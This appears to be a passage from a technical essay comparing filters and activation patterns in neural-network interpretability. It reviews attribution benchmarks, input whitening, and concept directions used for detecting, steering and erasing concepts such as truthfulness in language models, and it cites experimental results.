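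The other benchmark adds three to five artificial lesions to each real brain scan, and the network must classify them as compact or irregular. The table below gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The transport distance is how far the map's total importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The misplaced share is the proportion of that importance that lies outside the lesions.

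| Method | Distance, all scores | Misplaced, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Misplaced, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
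| Guided BackProp | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |

When all scores count, both edge detectors and every gradient method beat PatternLocal on both measures. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect this is because PatternLocal and LIME spread small scores over many superpixels. They consider it more realistic to keep only regions with scores above 0.9 of the maximum. With this threshold, PatternLocal has the smallest transport distance, but all five gradient methods they tested still place a smaller share of their importance outside the lesions on average than PatternLocal does, though the results vary greatly between images.

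These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. It improves on LIME in all four columns, and its strongest scores lie fairly close to the lesions. But 83% of the importance in those scores falls outside the lesions, partly because superpixels don't follow the lesions' outlines. The method also compares the same location across the training set, so it needs images that line up with one another, as brain scans usually do but ordinary photographs don't.

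### Decorrelating the images first

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* also uses images to test its five ways of decorrelating the inputs, with 16 attribution methods and an 8-by-8-pixel version of XAI-TRIS.

Sphering multiplies the inputs by Σ^(−1/2), which makes them uncorrelated with equal variances while keeping each new feature close to an old one. To give the same output, the weights must change from w to Σ^(1/2) w. These new weights are halfway between the filter w and the pattern's direction Σw. In the running example, they are about (0.83, −0.55), so the second is 67% as large as the first, down from 100%.

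Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict. The first sensor becomes x1 − x2 = t, and the second becomes x2 − 0.8 x1 = 0.2 e − 0.8 t. The best weights are now (1, 0), so the suppressor's weight disappears, as it did in the paper's two-feature problem. But the new second feature has a correlation of −0.89 with the target. The zero weight applies to this new feature, and if it were displayed at the original sensor's position, it would describe that sensor correctly only by coincidence.

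On the images, the methods ranked in almost the reverse order from the two-feature problem. Sphering and two closely related transformations brought the average scores for correlated noise nearly up to those for independent noise. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening helped least. With many pixels, partial regression no longer removes the correlations completely. Cholesky whitening processes the pixels in a fixed order, so its result depends on which pixel comes first.

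The gains also varied considerably between attribution methods and between networks, and the paper concludes that whitening offers no fundamental protection against false attributions. That would require the data to contain no more independent signals and disturbances than features. Otherwise, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative parts into the new features, which may make the explanations worse. Whitening also requires training a new network on the transformed images, so it can't help explain a network already in use.

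## Concept directions inside neural networks

Attribution methods score a network's inputs, but researchers also look for concepts in its activations, the numbers that the neurons of one layer pass to the next. They run the network on examples with and without a concept, such as true and false statements, and train a linear classifier called a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. Many then treat the probe's weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the concept. But the activations take the place of the sensors here, so a neuron may again get a large weight even if its activation carries no information about the concept.

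### For two classes, the pattern is the difference between the means

Let x be the activations, and let the label t be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. A share π of the examples has the concept. Their average activations are μ1, and those of the other examples are μ0. The product of x and t is zero whenever t is 0, so it averages π μ1, and

Cov(x, t) = π μ1 − π (π μ1 + (1 − π) μ0) = π (1 − π) (μ1 − μ0)

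The variance of t is π (1 − π), so dividing by it leaves the difference between the class means, μ1 − μ0. A probe's weights are its filter. As shown earlier, its activation pattern is proportional to this mean difference if it is a least-squares or LDA probe, but not always if it is another kind of probe.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives this identity from the regression that Haufe and colleagues use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) also cite Haufe and colleagues for the distinction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recommends the mean difference without citing Haufe and colleagues, so calling its two kinds of direction a filter and a pattern is an interpretation from outside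 the paper. The calculations below with two or three activations don't come from any of these papers.

The two directions are sometimes nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression weights with mean differences in two language models. The average cosine similarities in the two models are 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The paper suggests that the classifier may be preferable when the classes overlap more, because its weights then differ from the mean difference in a way that improves classification. This improvement is a good reason to use the weights for detection, but not for other purposes.

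### Detecting, locating and steering

Concept directions have three main uses. Detecting a concept in a new example requires the filter, as it did for the interface. Locating the concept requires the pattern, as it did for the surgeon. The third use is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs to change its output.

Suppose that the two sensors in the running example are activations, and that the next layer computes y = x1 − x2. We can steer with the pattern or with the filter:

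| Vector added | New activations | Change in y | Equivalent change in t and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | (t + e + 1, e) | 1 | t rises by 1 |
| w = (1, −1) | (t + e + 1, e − 1) | 2 | t rises by 2 and e falls by 1 |

Adding a has the same effect as a stronger signal. Adding w also alters x2, which the signal never touches.

Adding w still changes y more per unit of length than adding a does (1.41, the length of w, compared with 1). Adding a vector v changes y by w·v, which for a given length of v is largest when v points along w. If the later layers computed only y, w would be the best steering vector.

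But later layers also use the activations to compute other things. Adding w lowers x2, so a neuron that reads x2 to track e would respond as if the disturbance had fallen. The probe is also not part of the network, which may read the concept with different weights. In the earlier three-channel example, the signal direction is (1, 0, 1) and the distractor direction is (1, 1, 0). A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) recovers t exactly, and so does a later layer with weights (0, 0, 1), which reads only the third activation. Adding the probe's weights to the activations leaves this layer's output unchanged, while adding the signal direction raises it by 1.

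Adding the signal direction a moves every readout r that passes the signal at full strength by the same amount, because r·a = 1 by definition. The effect of adding the probe's weights depends on how much they resemble the network's own readout weights. I think this is the best theoretical argument for steering with the mean difference. Like the pattern in general, this argument depends on the distractor not varying with the concept.

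The effect of adding a direction can also change with depth. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) fits a mean difference on prompts where a language model judges answers with "Yes" or "No". At three-quarters of the network's depth, adding this direction also shifts the model toward the verdict "correct" when it must answer A or B, whichever letter means "correct". At nine-tenths of the depth, the effect reverses for one of the two letter assignments.

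### Concept activation vectors in image networks

In image recognition, researchers call such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and usually take it from the weights of a linear SVM. A sensitivity test called TCAV multiplies the CAV by the gradient of the network's output to estimate whether a stronger concept would raise that output. Suppose the output in the running example is x2, which doesn't depend on t. Using the pattern a as the CAV correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, but using the weight vector w gives −1, as if the concept lowered the output. Pahde and colleagues demonstrate this error in two dimensions and propose using the pattern instead.

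They tested the proposal on image networks, using concepts they controlled. They added a timestamp to some melanoma photographs, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated pictures of birds in which a single body part defined each class. They defined the correct direction as the change in activations between versions of an image without and with the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three data sets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the SVM weights were. The weights, however, were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

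This definition of the correct direction favours the pattern, since averaging many such changes gives a mean difference. The bird data provide a more independent test, because a network can classify these birds only by the defining part. A TCAV score is the share of images in which the concept raises the output, so 0.5 suggests no influence. These networks should therefore score as far from 0.5 as possible. The pattern gave this result for all three networks tested, but the weight-based CAVs did so only for ResNet18.

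Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to stop networks from relying on the timestamp or the brightness. They trained each network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV, then measured its accuracy on test images that all contained the artifact.

| Network | Artifact | No correction | Best weight-based CAV | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
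| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The pattern did best in three of these four cases, but it lowered ResNet18's accuracy on images without the timestamp from 0.84 to 0.76, while the weight-based corrections kept it at 0.82 or more. For real band-aids in skin photographs, the pattern didn't improve the accuracy of either network. Pahde and colleagues recommend weights over patterns for telling whether an image contains a concept.

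### Truth directions in language models

Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that distinguishes true from false statements in the LLaMA-2 language models. They note that the weights from logistic regression can deviate from the truth direction because they also cancel another feature. Their alternative, mass-mean probing, takes the mean difference (the pattern) as the truth direction and uses it to steer the model. To classify new statements from the same data set, it uses the LDA weights (the filter).

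The steering test used directions fitted on one kind of statement, such as claims about which country a city is in. Each direction was added or subtracted while the model labelled translations of Spanish words as true or false. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect. A score of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

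| Statements used to fit the direction | Model size | Logistic regression: false to true, true to false | Mean difference: false to true, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13 billion parameters | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Cities | 70 billion | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 13 billion | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | 70 billion | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
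| Likely and unlikely text | 13 billion | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70 billion | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The mean difference beat logistic regression in 17 of 20 comparisons, including those that used two further training sets about the sizes of numbers. In the three exceptions, the larger model had to treat true statements as false.

The last two rows show that successful steering doesn't establish what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark fitted these directions on text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how probable its last word was. The mean difference still changed the models' verdicts considerably. In the translation statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a probability direction could easily be mistaken for a truth direction.

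The comparison also uses vectors of different lengths for the two methods. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For logistic regression, the scaled vector's length equals the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between them. In the running example, with a as the mean difference, this scaling shrinks the filter to (0.5, −0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Logistic regression's weaker effect may therefore come partly from its shorter vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) likewise finds that a classifier's vector can have roughly the right direction but be much too short.

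### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker made the comparison fairer by limiting how much each vector disturbed a model's predictions on unrelated text. They also tested a whole range of directions between the filter and the pattern:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0)

Here Σ_W is the covariance matrix within the classes. A small λ gives a filter-like direction, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the running example with independent noise of variance 1 in each sensor, λ = 0 gives the direction (1, −0.8). λ = 5, the average noise variance per sensor, gives (1, −0.4), and the direction approaches (1, 0) as λ grows.

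The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The detection score was how often a random example with the concept scored above a random example without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The best λ was larger for steering than for detection in all six combinations of model and concept. A further test at ten depths per model found the same order in 59 of 60 cases.

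For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the shape of the steering curves fairly well (correlation of 0.91 or higher) by assuming that a model responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference. This suggests that the models don't read truthfulness with the probe's weights. If they did, a push along those weights would have the largest effect for its length. It had less effect than a push along the mean difference, even though the limit on side effects allowed it to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

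They also transferred directions between models, where filters and patterns transform differently. If we multiply x1 by 10, the signal direction becomes (10, 0), but the exact filter becomes (0.1, −1). In general, a linear map that converts one model's activations into another's also converts a steering vector, but a probe needs the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the detection performance above chance, and transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. Some of the loss in steering may arise because the maps fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral text used to estimate them.

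A mean difference can also steer well without being a general direction for a concept. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, inserted them into runs where the model had to answer directly, and labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct. For each question, they subtracted half the mean of the failed states from the mean of the successful ones. Rotating one hidden state to this direction raised the accuracy of direct answers in LLaMA 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning. But labelling the states requires knowing the correct answers, and a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left the accuracy at 46%. The per-question directions may therefore contain information about the individual answers.

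### Where the mean difference does worse

The mean difference did less well on sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best intermediate direction on one half of the test data, and on the other half it steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the start of a closing sentence. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank from 56 to 31% in the third. For truthfulness in the Gemma model, matching the texts had the opposite effect, and the filter-like direction became 30% more effective than the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this mainly to the mean difference becoming weaker after they removed an instruction from the prompt.

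A mean difference failed by a larger margin in one image-generation experiment. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model towards pictures of the kuvasz, a breed of dog. A classifier recognized the breed in 6.2% of the images made with a mean difference and 30.5% of those made with a learned direction. In a simplified Gaussian model, the learned direction follows a covariance-weighted separation of the classes, as a filter does. The result covers only one breed, so it doesn't show how often mean differences fail in image models.

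A single vector may also be too simple. In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) use a quadratic probe, so the steering direction depends on the current activations. They report that this method matches or improves on constant steering vectors for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The mean difference sometimes detects concepts surprisingly well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer they studied, and the mean difference was among the best detectors. This seems to contradict the theory that a filter detects best, but that theory holds only while the distractors behave as they did in training. Wu and colleagues trained on 144 texts per concept and included harder negative examples only in the test set. For steering, prompting the model beat every method that changed its activations.

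If the distractor direction in the running example changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the filter (1, −1) returns t + 2e, while reading the activations along a returns t + e. The filter then lets through four times as much disturbance variance as reading along a does. Marks and Tegmark used the LDA weights only when the training and test statements came from the same data set.

### Removing a concept

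To check, for example, whether a network depends on a concept, researchers often try to delete it from the activations by projecting out a direction, which means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. In the running example, projecting out the filter (1, −1) leaves e + t/2 in both activations, so the concept is still detectable. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves (0, e), which contains no information about t. In general, projecting out the mean difference makes the two class means equal, so the concept can no longer be detected with least squares, though a nonlinear probe might still detect it.

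Projecting out the pattern also removes the distractor from x1, which could be a problem if the distractor is another concept that the network needs. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) addresses this in image generators by multiplying the target concept's direction by the inverse covariance matrix of the concepts to be kept. This is the filter formula with those concepts as the noise. In the running example, projecting out the filter leaves the distractor direction (1, 1) unchanged, but it also leaves some of the signal.

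Using the filter and the pattern together avoids both errors. Subtracting the estimated signal, a (w·x), leaves exactly the distractor, (e, e).

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares two methods of removing the activation differences that distinguish a language model's correct answers from its errors. The first applies a single learned projection, which reduced detection to chance in all five models tested. The second repeatedly finds and removes a direction that predicts correctness, and detection scores were still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds. The second result fits the two-sensor example, where removing a good detector's direction leaves part of the signal behind, but the paper's removal tests don't include the mean difference.
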